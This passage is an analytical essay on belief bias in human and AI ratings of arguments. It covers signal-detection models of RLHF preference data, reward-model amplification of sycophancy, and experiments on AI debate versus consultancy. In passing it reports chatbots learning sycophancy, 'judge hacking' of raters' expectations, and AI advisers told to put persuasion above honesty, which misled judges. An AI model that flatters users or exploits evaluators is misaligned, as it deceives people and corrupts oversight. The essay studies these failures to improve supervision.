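It can be reasonable for people to use their prior belief in a conclusion when rating an argument for it. But if they then treat the rating as further evidence for the conclusion, they count the belief twice, because the rating already reflects it.

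If the two judges who were 95 and 5 percent sure of the conclusion have not examined the argument, their ratings of 63 and 3 percent come entirely from their prior beliefs and the general mix of arguments. In that case they have learned nothing, so their confidence in the conclusion should not change.

Now suppose the doubtful judge forgets where the 3 percent came from and assumes it came from examining an argument that started with a 50 percent chance of being sound. To lower the chance this far, the examination would have to turn up evidence about 29 times as likely to be found in a flawed argument as in a sound one. In the example, all arguments for false conclusions are flawed, compared with a third of arguments for true ones. The evidence would therefore be only about 0.36 times as likely if the conclusion were true as if it were false (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/29). Multiplying the judge's original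 odds of 5 to 95 by 0.36 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

The same mistake raises the confident judge from 95 to about 97 percent. The judges are now further apart, and each thinks the argument is the reason. If they repeat the mistake with more arguments, they will keep moving apart.

One person can also double-count another's beliefs. An editor might ask ten readers to rate how sound an article's argument is, and take a high average as support for its conclusion. If the readers already believed the conclusion, the editor may have learned mostly what they thought before reading the article. The editor could ask the readers what they think of the conclusion, or ask them to set it aside and assess the evidence, but should not treat a mixture of the two as an independent assessment. Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings of arguments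 face the same problem.

### Changing one's mind

Ratings alone can't show whether people double-count their beliefs, because two people who reason well may rate the same argument differently. How people change their minds afterwards is more informative.

A 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show double-counting. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting the opposite. Each side thought the study supporting its own position was better, and afterwards reported more extreme views. Researchers have often explained such polarisation by motivated reasoning, but the two judges in the example polarise without wanting the conclusion to be true or false.

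In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) found no polarisation. They asked 124 students in San Diego for their opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read and rated six arguments on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favour of a position on one issue, all against on another, and evenly divided on the third. The students read nothing about the other three issues, which served as a comparison.

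The students' ratings of the arguments strongly reflected their prior opinions. But on average the students moved toward the position they had read arguments for, and mixed arguments left their opinions almost unchanged. These shifts did not detectably depend on which side a student had started on. Students moved further toward arguments they had rated highly, whether or not they had initially agreed. Those with strong convictions tended to keep their original views, while those with weaker ones became slightly more moderate.

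This is roughly how people should respond under Bayes's rule. People with different beliefs can rate an argument differently, but good evidence should not move them away from the conclusion it supports unless they have reason to distrust the source. The severe double-counting in the example, where reading an argument for a conclusion makes the doubtful judge more doubtful, does not seem common in this group.

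A milder bias is still possible. Students' ratings partly reflected their prior beliefs and predicted how far their views changed, so those beliefs may have influenced them a second time through the ratings. If this effect were large, supporters' views should have shifted further than opponents' after reading favourable arguments. The analysis found no sign of that, but 124 students may be too few to reveal a modest difference. The experiment also tested the direction of the changes more than their size, so it might not have detected students whose views shifted in the right direction but only half as far as they should have.

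Some evidence on deliberation also suggests that people try to fit arguments to their beliefs rather than to what they want to be true. *Reasoning about climate change* compared people's intuitive judgments of arguments with their judgments after deliberating. One theory is that people use deliberation to defend their political side. Another is that deliberation makes their judgments more consistent with what they already believe. The results partly supported the second theory and gave no unique support to the first. The effect appeared only for arguments against the reality or seriousness of climate change, possibly because people had already heard the arguments on the other side and did not need time to judge them.

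## What belief bias predicts for ratings of AI arguments

A rater's choice between two AI responses may reflect what the rater already believed as well as how good the arguments are. Claims about how much this distorts training are still mostly predictions, because the main studies of real ratings did not measure what raters believed beforehand.

In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Suppose one AI response advises switching because the first pick is right only a third of the time and the host's choice doesn't change that. Another claims that switching makes no difference because two doors remain and each is equally likely to hide the prize. Switching is correct, but many people expect the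 odds to be even.

### Three questions for a rater

When a developer asks raters only whether an answer is right, they can legitimately use their prior beliefs as evidence. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia does not need to study an argument that the capital is Sydney. Prior beliefs mislead raters when those beliefs are wrong, as they often are about the Monty Hall problem. Belief bias therefore predicts that raters will do well overall but make many of their mistakes on answers that are surprising and correct. Developers have the most to gain from such answers, since a chatbot that only confirms what raters already think is of limited use.

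A rater's belief about the answer is much less useful for judging whether the reasoning supports it. In the Monty Hall problem, a rater can work out whether the host's choice affects the chance that the first pick is right without having any opinion about switching. Disbelief is a good reason to check the steps again, but raters will probably go further, accepting weak reasoning for answers they expect and finding fault with good reasoning for answers they don't.

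Raters often have to say which of two responses is better and decide for themselves how much the answer and the reasoning should count. When the responses reach different answers, the choice reflects both. If a rater prefers a response that says the odds in the Monty Hall problem are even over one that argues for switching, the developer sees only that choice and can't tell whether the rater misjudged the argument for switching or barely considered it.

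### A worked comparison

The 2018 meta-analysis of syllogism experiments by Trippas and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Its average estimates imply that validity made an argument seem about 0.9 standard deviations stronger, while a believable conclusion made it seem about 0.57 standard deviations stronger.

Suppose that a sound argument in an AI response has the same advantage over a flawed one, and that an expected conclusion has the same advantage over an unexpected one. The rater forms an impression of each response and prefers the stronger. Each impression varies by one standard deviation, so the difference between them varies by √2. The probability of preferring the sound argument is then

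P = Φ((d′ + b) / √2)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. b is 0.57 if the rater expects the sound argument's conclusion, −0.57 if they expect the flawed argument's, and 0 if they have no expectation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the rater prefers the sound argument.

| Conclusion the rater expects | d′ = 0.9 | d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The sound argument's | 85 | 78 |
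| Neither | 74 | 64 |
| The flawed argument's | 59 | 48 |

A rater with a d′ of 0.9 prefers the sound argument more than half the time, even when they expect the other conclusion. In the same situation, a rater with a d′ of 0.5, about the level of the intuitive reasoners in the meta-analysis, prefers it slightly less than half the time. Training on that rater's choices would reward the wrong answer the rater expected.

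A d′ of 0.5 may not be unusually low. In an online study by Trippas and colleagues, people choosing between two abstract syllogisms had a d′ of about 0.4 to 0.5 by the same formula.

Relying on belief can still make a rater more accurate overall. If the rater with a d′ of 0.9 always expects one of the two conclusions, and is right 80 percent of the time, the rater will prefer the sound argument in about 80 percent of comparisons, compared with 74 percent without expectations. Expectations raise overall accuracy only if they are right more than about 56 percent of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy might therefore not notice that the rater did much worse on surprising answers.

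The same estimates give predictions for a rater who judges one argument at a time. Suppose this rater has a d′ of 0.9 and, when conclusions are neutral, accepts a third of flawed arguments and rejects a third of sound ones. If expected conclusions lower the rater's threshold for acceptance by half of 0.57 and unexpected ones raise it by the same amount, the rater will accept 43 percent of flawed arguments with expected conclusions and 23 percent of those with unexpected ones.

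These predictions assume that results from syllogisms carry over to AI responses. That is a strong assumption, because AI responses are longer, they make factual claims as well as inferences, and raters may be able to look things up. The figures could be too high, but they could also be too low, since belief had a larger effect than quality in the experiments with political arguments. The calculation also treats a rater's impressions of the two responses as independent and gives belief the same weight on every question.

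The table also assumes, less obviously, that belief affects comparisons between arguments. Belief could lower the threshold for accepting an argument or make the argument seem stronger. These have the same effect when people judge one argument at a time, but not when they choose between two. The table's predictions hold if belief makes an argument seem stronger, or if raters prefer whichever response exceeds its own threshold by more. If raters compare only strengths and belief affects only the threshold, they will prefer the sound argument equally often in all three rows. The forced-choice experiments of Trippas and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the two conclusions in each pair were equally believable.

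### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r. The probability that raters prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. For the rater with a d′ of 0.9, the sound argument scores 1.74 higher than the flawed one when the rater expects the sound argument's conclusion, 1.03 higher when the rater has no expectation, and 0.37 higher when the rater expects the flawed argument's conclusion. For the rater with a d′ of 0.5, the difference in that last case is −0.08, so the reward model scores the flawed argument slightly higher.

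*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when developers train a chatbot on such scores, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training aims for a high reward while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives response A rather than B by e^(β(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

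Suppose the chatbot initially gives the sound and the flawed argument equally often, and β is 10. If the score difference is 0.37, training raises the sound argument's share to 98 percent. If the difference is −0.08, the share falls to 31 percent, or to 9 percent if β is 30. Training can therefore turn a slim majority among raters into a chatbot that almost always gives the argument they favored, whether it is sound or flawed.

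A moderate bias might do little harm on its own, because raters who prefer the sound argument only 59 percent of the time still push the chatbot toward it. But the smaller margin is easier for other influences to reverse. If better writing earned the flawed argument an extra 0.5 of reward, that argument would score higher than the sound one when raters expected its conclusion, but not when they had no expectation.

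A real reward model also has to score responses to questions that no rater has seen. If raters usually prefer the expected answer because it is usually right, the model may learn to favour conventional answers even where they are wrong. A chatbot could also learn to exploit what raters expect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

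Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's views even when they are mistaken. They show that a reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in these comparisons favour it.

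Raters can choose agreeing responses more often than corrections even when corrections get the higher average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the correction is unusually good. They prefer agreement 54 percent of the time on average, but the average log-odds of preferring it are about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward. The average reward determines whether training increases agreement or correction only when training pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can matter more than the average.

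The same mathematics applies to belief bias if "agrees with the user" is replaced with "reaches the conclusion raters expect", but Shapira and colleagues' experiments tested only agreement with users. They took factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The theory predicts this, but the experiment does not show whether the raters behind those reward models favoured agreement, or why.

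Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tracked the effect of a slight bias in scores over the course of training. They trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. They then measured how often the trained model agreed with users when it should have corrected them. After 10 training steps, this rate was 0.3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

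The researchers picked 20 values likely to produce this effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. The bias also came from the judge's instructions, not from any belief about the answers. Still, the result is direct evidence that training can amplify a small bias in the scores.

### More raters and matched conclusions

Developers can reduce random mistakes by collecting more ratings, but if belief bias leads raters to prefer the unsound argument more often than not, more ratings make the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater independently prefers the sound argument 59 percent of the time, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 97 percent of the time. If each prefers it only 48 percent of the time because they all expect the other conclusion, a majority of 101 will prefer it about 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 only 11 percent.

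The effect of belief bias on average ratings depends on whether raters share the belief. If half of them expect one conclusion and half expect the other, they prefer the sound argument 72 percent of the time on average, almost the same as if they had no expectations. Recruiting raters who disagree with each other should therefore help with political questions, but not with a misconception that nearly everyone holds.

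Alternatively, a rater could compare two arguments for the same conclusion, such as the correct argument for switching doors and the flawed argument that the host has removed one door of three and so left a two-thirds chance. Any shift due to belief then applies equally to both arguments and should cancel out. The rater with a d′ of 0.9 should prefer the sound argument 74 percent of the time, whether or not they believe that switching is better.

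The forced-choice experiments support this only for syllogisms that people saw together. Reading two long responses one after the other is more like viewing one set of premises at a time, so matching conclusions may not remove every effect of belief.

Matched comparisons also give a reward model no information about which conclusion to prefer. If Shapira and colleagues' argument is right, these comparisons don't change any existing gap between the two conclusions, unless what the model learns about good reasoning carries over. A developer would still need another way to find out which answer is right, such as using an answer key or asking experts separately.

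### Agreement in preference data

The best-known evidence from real ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. They used a language model to label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether they matched the user's views, then used these labels to predict which response the crowdworker had preferred.

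Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped a response. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. On the scale of the worked comparison, a change from 50 to 56 percent is about 0.2 standard deviations, well below the 0.57 for a believable conclusion. The two are not strictly comparable, because labelling errors would shrink the first estimate, and the feature concerns the user's views, which the rater may not share.

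Sharma and colleagues also tested raters other than the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a chatbot write persuasive responses that agreed with each one, and corrections with explanations. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for the misconceptions that another chatbot, Claude 2, had rated more plausible. For the most plausible misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 45 percent of the time.

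Belief bias predicts this trend if the crowdworkers also found these misconceptions more plausible. Ordinary difficulty predicts it too, since people who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one will choose the correction about half the time. A shared belief in the misconception could push that rate clearly below half, which would be stronger evidence of bias, but the reward model's rate did not fall that low.

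Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from competing chatbots, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, and the researchers took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

The two responses were equally agreeable in most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and in about 40 percent of pairs from HH-RLHF. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable response 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

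| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. Preferring agreement in those cases is hardly a bias, although a reward model trained on many of them might still learn to reward agreement. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment participants leaned slightly against it.

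Shapira and colleagues suggest a reason to expect such differences. A rater may favour agreement out of kindness to the user or because the rater shares the user's belief. They call the second cause self-agreement, and it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the comparison is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in their questions, chatbots and instructions.

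### Deference and liking agreement

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes sycophancy as a relation between the prompt's content and the response, in which the response agrees with what the user believes. Belief bias depends on the rater's own beliefs, so the two coincide only when the rater and user hold the same beliefs. A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any new ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short user profile before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

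Raters may also accept an answer just because an AI system gave it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this deference, known as automation bias, from a preference for information that supports one's existing beliefs. Deference can be sensible when the system is usually right and the rater knows little about the subject. It can also lead a rater who has seen the system's conclusion to believe it before checking the argument.

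*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives an example of deference in a task where opinions about the answer should matter little. Annotators checked labels that an AI system had added to tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes. They may have differed from the other annotators in other ways too, but beliefs about emissions figures are unlikely to explain the result.

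Deference to an AI system should affect ratings most when raters judge a single response. When they compare two responses from the same system, trust in that system gives them no reason to prefer either one.

Researchers can use the Monty Hall problem to separate the effects of belief bias, a preference for agreement with the user, and deference to the AI system. Suppose a user writes that switching doors seems better, and a rater who expects even odds compares a response that favours switching with one that says the odds are even. Belief bias would lead the rater to choose the even-odds response, a preference for agreement would favour the switching response, and deference to the system would favour neither. To find such cases in real data, researchers would need to record what raters believed before they saw the responses.

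## Experiments with people judging AI arguments

In three recent studies, researchers asked people what they believed before an AI system argued with them. The researchers were testing how well people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, not trying to reproduce the classic experiments on belief bias. But they recorded the belief, the argument and the final judgment in each case, which is enough to look for the same pattern.

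Two of the studies compared methods called consultancy and debate. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and a judge then decides. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser will do no better than chance. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

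### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges in the United States. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that earlier researchers had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks.

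Each judge first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of written argument, during which they could ask questions, and gave a final answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, which the judges could not check. In consultancy, its instructions put persuading the judge ahead of complete honesty.

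The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the arguments, from 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges' accuracy was about 10 points higher after a debate than after consultancy (p < .01). The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptical ones, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was not itself significant (p = .13), so we can't conclude that debate helps only people with mainstream views.

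The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" are also weak evidence of what a judge believed about a particular claim. Both groups' first answers were about equally accurate. Someone might reject the claim about cloth masks because they trust masks in general. The judge's own first answer is a better measure for studying belief bias.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because differences between the judges could explain some of debate's 10-point advantage. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and only 51 went on to the debates. Rahman and colleagues selected those 51 partly for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. The judges in the debates were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only 2 points more accurate than in consultancy, so they don't seem to have known much more about the claims, but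 careful people may still be better at weighing arguments.

### The consultancy results as a two-by-two

In each consultancy session, the adviser's position was either correct or wrong, and either matched or opposed the judge's first answer. These four combinations resemble the four kinds of problem in the 1983 syllogism experiments, with correctness in place of validity and agreement with the judge's first answer in place of believability.

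Rahman and colleagues did not present their results this way, but they published the judges' final accuracy for each combination. Where the adviser was wrong, 100 minus that accuracy is the percentage of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the adviser. The table compares these percentages with the average endorsement rates from 1983.

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge ended up with it (%) | Matching kind of syllogism | Endorsed in 1983 (%) |
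|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, matched first answer | 135 | 89.6 | Valid, believable | 89 |
| Correct, opposed first answer | 83 | 74.7 | Valid, unbelievable | 56 |
| Wrong, matched first answer | 90 | 81.1 | Invalid, believable | 71 |
| Wrong, opposed first answer | 140 | 50.7 | Invalid, unbelievable | 10 |

The pattern resembles the logic-by-belief interaction. Whether the adviser was correct made a difference of about 8 points when the adviser's position matched the judge's first answer and 24 points when it opposed that answer. The interaction is about 15 points, roughly half the size of the one in 1983. It was nearly the same for mainstream and sceptical judges, although mainstream judges were easier to mislead. A wrong adviser who opposed the judge's first answer prevailed in 61 percent of sessions with mainstream judges and 39 percent with sceptical ones.

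As with syllogisms, the interaction in raw percentages doesn't show that people judge more carefully when they disagree. The acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for matching positions and 0.65 for opposed ones, a difference no larger than its standard error. The results are consistent with judges having a lower threshold for accepting arguments for positions they already held, but discriminating equally well in both cases.

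The comparison with syllogisms is also limited because correctness differs from validity, and an adviser can defend a true claim with a bad argument. The 68 judges gave several answers each, so the 448 sessions contain less independent information than 448 sessions with different judges would. Even if every session were independent, the interaction would be slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

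A subtler problem is that the judges' first answers were not randomly assigned. When the adviser agreed with a judge's first answer, the judge had started out right if the adviser was correct and wrong if the adviser was not. Judges who started out right may have known more about the claim and been more reluctant to change their minds. If so, some of their apparent skill at evaluating the adviser's argument was knowledge they already had.

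A judge who reasoned perfectly would also be more likely to accept a position that matched their first answer, because in these sessions such positions were correct 60 percent of the time, while positions that opposed it were correct 37 percent of the time. In the standard signal detection model, the ideal gap between the thresholds for the two kinds of position is the difference between the log-odds of these percentages (0.93) divided by d′. With a d′ of 0.5, about the average here, the ideal gap is 1.9 standard deviations, but the judges' thresholds differed by only about 0.7.

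By this standard, the judges gave their first answers too little weight. They ended up with the adviser's position in 73 percent of sessions, although it was correct in only 49 percent. If they had ignored the adviser, they would have been right slightly more often. The calculation is rough, because it pools different people and the judges could not know how often their first answers were right. But it suggests that trusting the adviser too much led to more errors than sticking too firmly to a prior belief.

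### Losing right answers and correcting wrong ones

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study of 507 people judging claims about science and technology. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates and was the adviser in consultancy. Each person took part in only one session, which avoids practice effects and repeated answers.

The topics were ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. The judges first chose between two general statements about a topic, and then between two specific ones. For supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether anyone had built a reliable one. One specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then decided such flights were not viable.

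In the debate on this question, the debater defending the wrong answer argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who thinks nobody has built a supersonic airliner would find this argument strong, but one who remembers Concorde would find it worthless.

Among the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028). Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

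The debate group's accuracy started low, so it could have risen toward 50 percent if judges had simply guessed again. But 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched the other way. If switching had been unrelated to which answer was right, only 13 or 14 of those 23 judges would have switched to the right one.

Debate also seemed to weaken the influence of prior beliefs. Before reading a debate, judges with the right general belief were right about the specific question 62 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the wrong general belief. Afterwards the figures were 70 and 44 percent, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 26. In consultancy the gap barely changed, from 23 points to 24. The groups were small, and neither group's improvement in the debates was statistically significant on its own.

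Debate could raise accuracy by correcting more wrong answers or by preserving more right ones. The table shows these two effects separately, using the published percentages. For the COVID-19 claims, it covers only mainstream judges. Among sceptical judges, the two formats did not differ reliably in how answers changed (p = .39).

| Claims and format | Right first answers lost (%) | Wrong first answers corrected (%) |
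|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 36 | 42 |
| COVID-19, debate | 13 | 43 |
| Technology, consultancy | 44 | 41 |
| Technology, debate | 11 | 35 |

In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. This makes sense because someone always defends the right answer in a debate, while in half of the consultancy sessions only the judge does.

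The size of debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges accepted 84 percent of the adviser's correct positions and rejected 37 percent of its wrong ones. If they had responded the same way to an adviser who was right 75 percent of the time, their accuracy would have been about 72 percent, slightly higher than after a debate. The two methods would have been equally accurate with an adviser who was right about 70 percent of the time. Many chatbots do better than that on ordinary questions, so an adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer is an unusually weak baseline for judging debate.

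Judges of a debate can also be swayed by things other than their prior beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 369 judges, found that features of presentation such as length and jargon shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 points overall.

### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which the AI system gives its own answer and is usually right. They used difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75 percent of them correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually, but not always, right.

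These experiments are mainly about belief in a source. In the first study, participants were right 55 percent of the time before getting any help, barely better than guessing. Few people have an opinion on which of two Lojban sentences is grammatical, so participants who came to believe one answer usually did so because the model had favoured it. In the syllogism experiments, by contrast, people already believed that some addictive things are not cigarettes, regardless of who said it.

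In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with a model. (The model is GPT-4 in the paper's introduction to this study but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, in its description of the method.) Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

The participants' final accuracy was 71 percent, so they would have done better by always following the model. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand, and only 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

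Reading arguments for both answers made people defer less to the model. Someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 74 percent confident in the model's answer on average, compared with 83 percent without the arguments. People who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, but the test for a benefit was not significant.

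A large benefit was unlikely because it is hard to improve on an adviser who is usually right. If a judge has a d′ of 0.9, about the average for syllogisms, knows that the model is right 75 percent of the time, and sets the ideal threshold, the judge would be right about 77 percent of the time. With a d′ of 0.5, the judge would gain only about a tenth of a percentage point over accepting every answer. An experiment can therefore find no overall benefit from a method that does help people catch errors, so accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong is worth reporting separately.

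After the main task, the participants judged 24 syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions, including the invalid argument that carpets are animals because all animals have hairs and carpets have hairs. People who did better on the syllogisms were slightly more accurate with the chatbot (r = .15). The score combined all 24 items, so this correlation reflects general logical skill more than belief bias. The correlation disappeared when the researchers added syllogism scores and numerical skill to their main analyses.

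The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer recorded an initial belief, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received research questions suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions did not improve final accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

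Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The experimenters attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people raised their confidence whenever they found support for any part of the answer. If so, people may have double-counted their trust in GPT-4, as in the earlier example of the two judges.

Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers were right 73 percent of the time. If research alone is that accurate, GPT-4 is right 75 percent of the time, and the two make unrelated errors, someone who combined them ideally would be right about 80 percent of the time. The freelancers fell well short of this, which is what we would expect if seeing the answer first had made their research less independent.

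But the shortfall could also arise if questions that mislead GPT-4 tend to mislead people searching the web, because the errors would then be related and the ideal figure would be lower. Ten people are also too few for a reliable baseline, especially since their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent. A better test would compare how people research the questions GPT-4 got wrong with and without having seen its answer.

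In the first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or deference. In the second study, some freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also examined whether groups judge better than individuals. They used existing judgments from 216 people in three of their experiments, sorting them into 72 trios whose members had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of trios before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

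The debate accounts for the rise of nearly 20 points in the trios' accuracy, and voting had a much smaller effect. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after the debate. If trio members make independent errors, a majority vote should raise this to about 63 percent, and the actual figure was almost exactly that. Weighting votes by confidence added only two correct trios out of 72, which is very weak evidence that it beats a simple majority.

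The trios' accuracy still depended on what most of their members had believed at the start. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86 percent of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, compared with 44 percent when most had started with the wrong one.

Panels with mixed beliefs might reduce this problem, but Carro and colleagues varied panel diversity only with AI judges. The COVID-19 study included mainstream and sceptical judges, but they worked alone, and the two groups' first answers were about equally accurate. Whether a mixed panel would do better depends on whether its members make different mistakes, and overall accuracy does not measure that.

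In another of the experiments, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after they read the debate, though the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve further with discussion, after which it was 62 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion.

Confidence is therefore a useful guide to accuracy only in some settings. Among people who had read debates, 61 percent of all final answers were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy stayed about the same. Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast using Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50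 percent" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. A developer who weighted votes by confidence after judges had heard only one adviser would risk giving the most weight to the judges whom the adviser had misled.

### Recording beliefs first

All three studies asked judges for their own answers before showing them any AI argument. Without those answers, it would be impossible to measure how often a judge gave up a correct answer or accepted a position they already held. A developer could also use them to find questions where most raters expect the same answer, then check those questions with experts.

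It is less clear whether stating a belief first makes someone a better judge. It might help people notice when they are relying on that belief, or make them reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. The order made no apparent difference in the experiments with political arguments, but those measured ratings of quality, not accuracy. In the three studies of AI advice, every judge gave a first answer, so there was no group to compare them with. To test the effect, researchers would need to ask a random half of the judges for their beliefs beforehand and compare the two halves' final accuracy, especially on questions where the AI system is wrong.

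## Belief bias in language models that reason and judge

Developers also use language models as raters, because models work faster and more cheaply than people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly serve as judges in both training and evaluation. If these models favour arguments with believable conclusions, replacing human raters with them will not remove belief bias from the ratings. It could make the bias more uniform, since copies of one model share the same beliefs.

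Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 (published in a journal in 2024) that language models show content effects like those of people. A content effect is any influence of an argument's subject matter on judgments of its logic, and belief bias is one example. The models they tested, now several generations old, often accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

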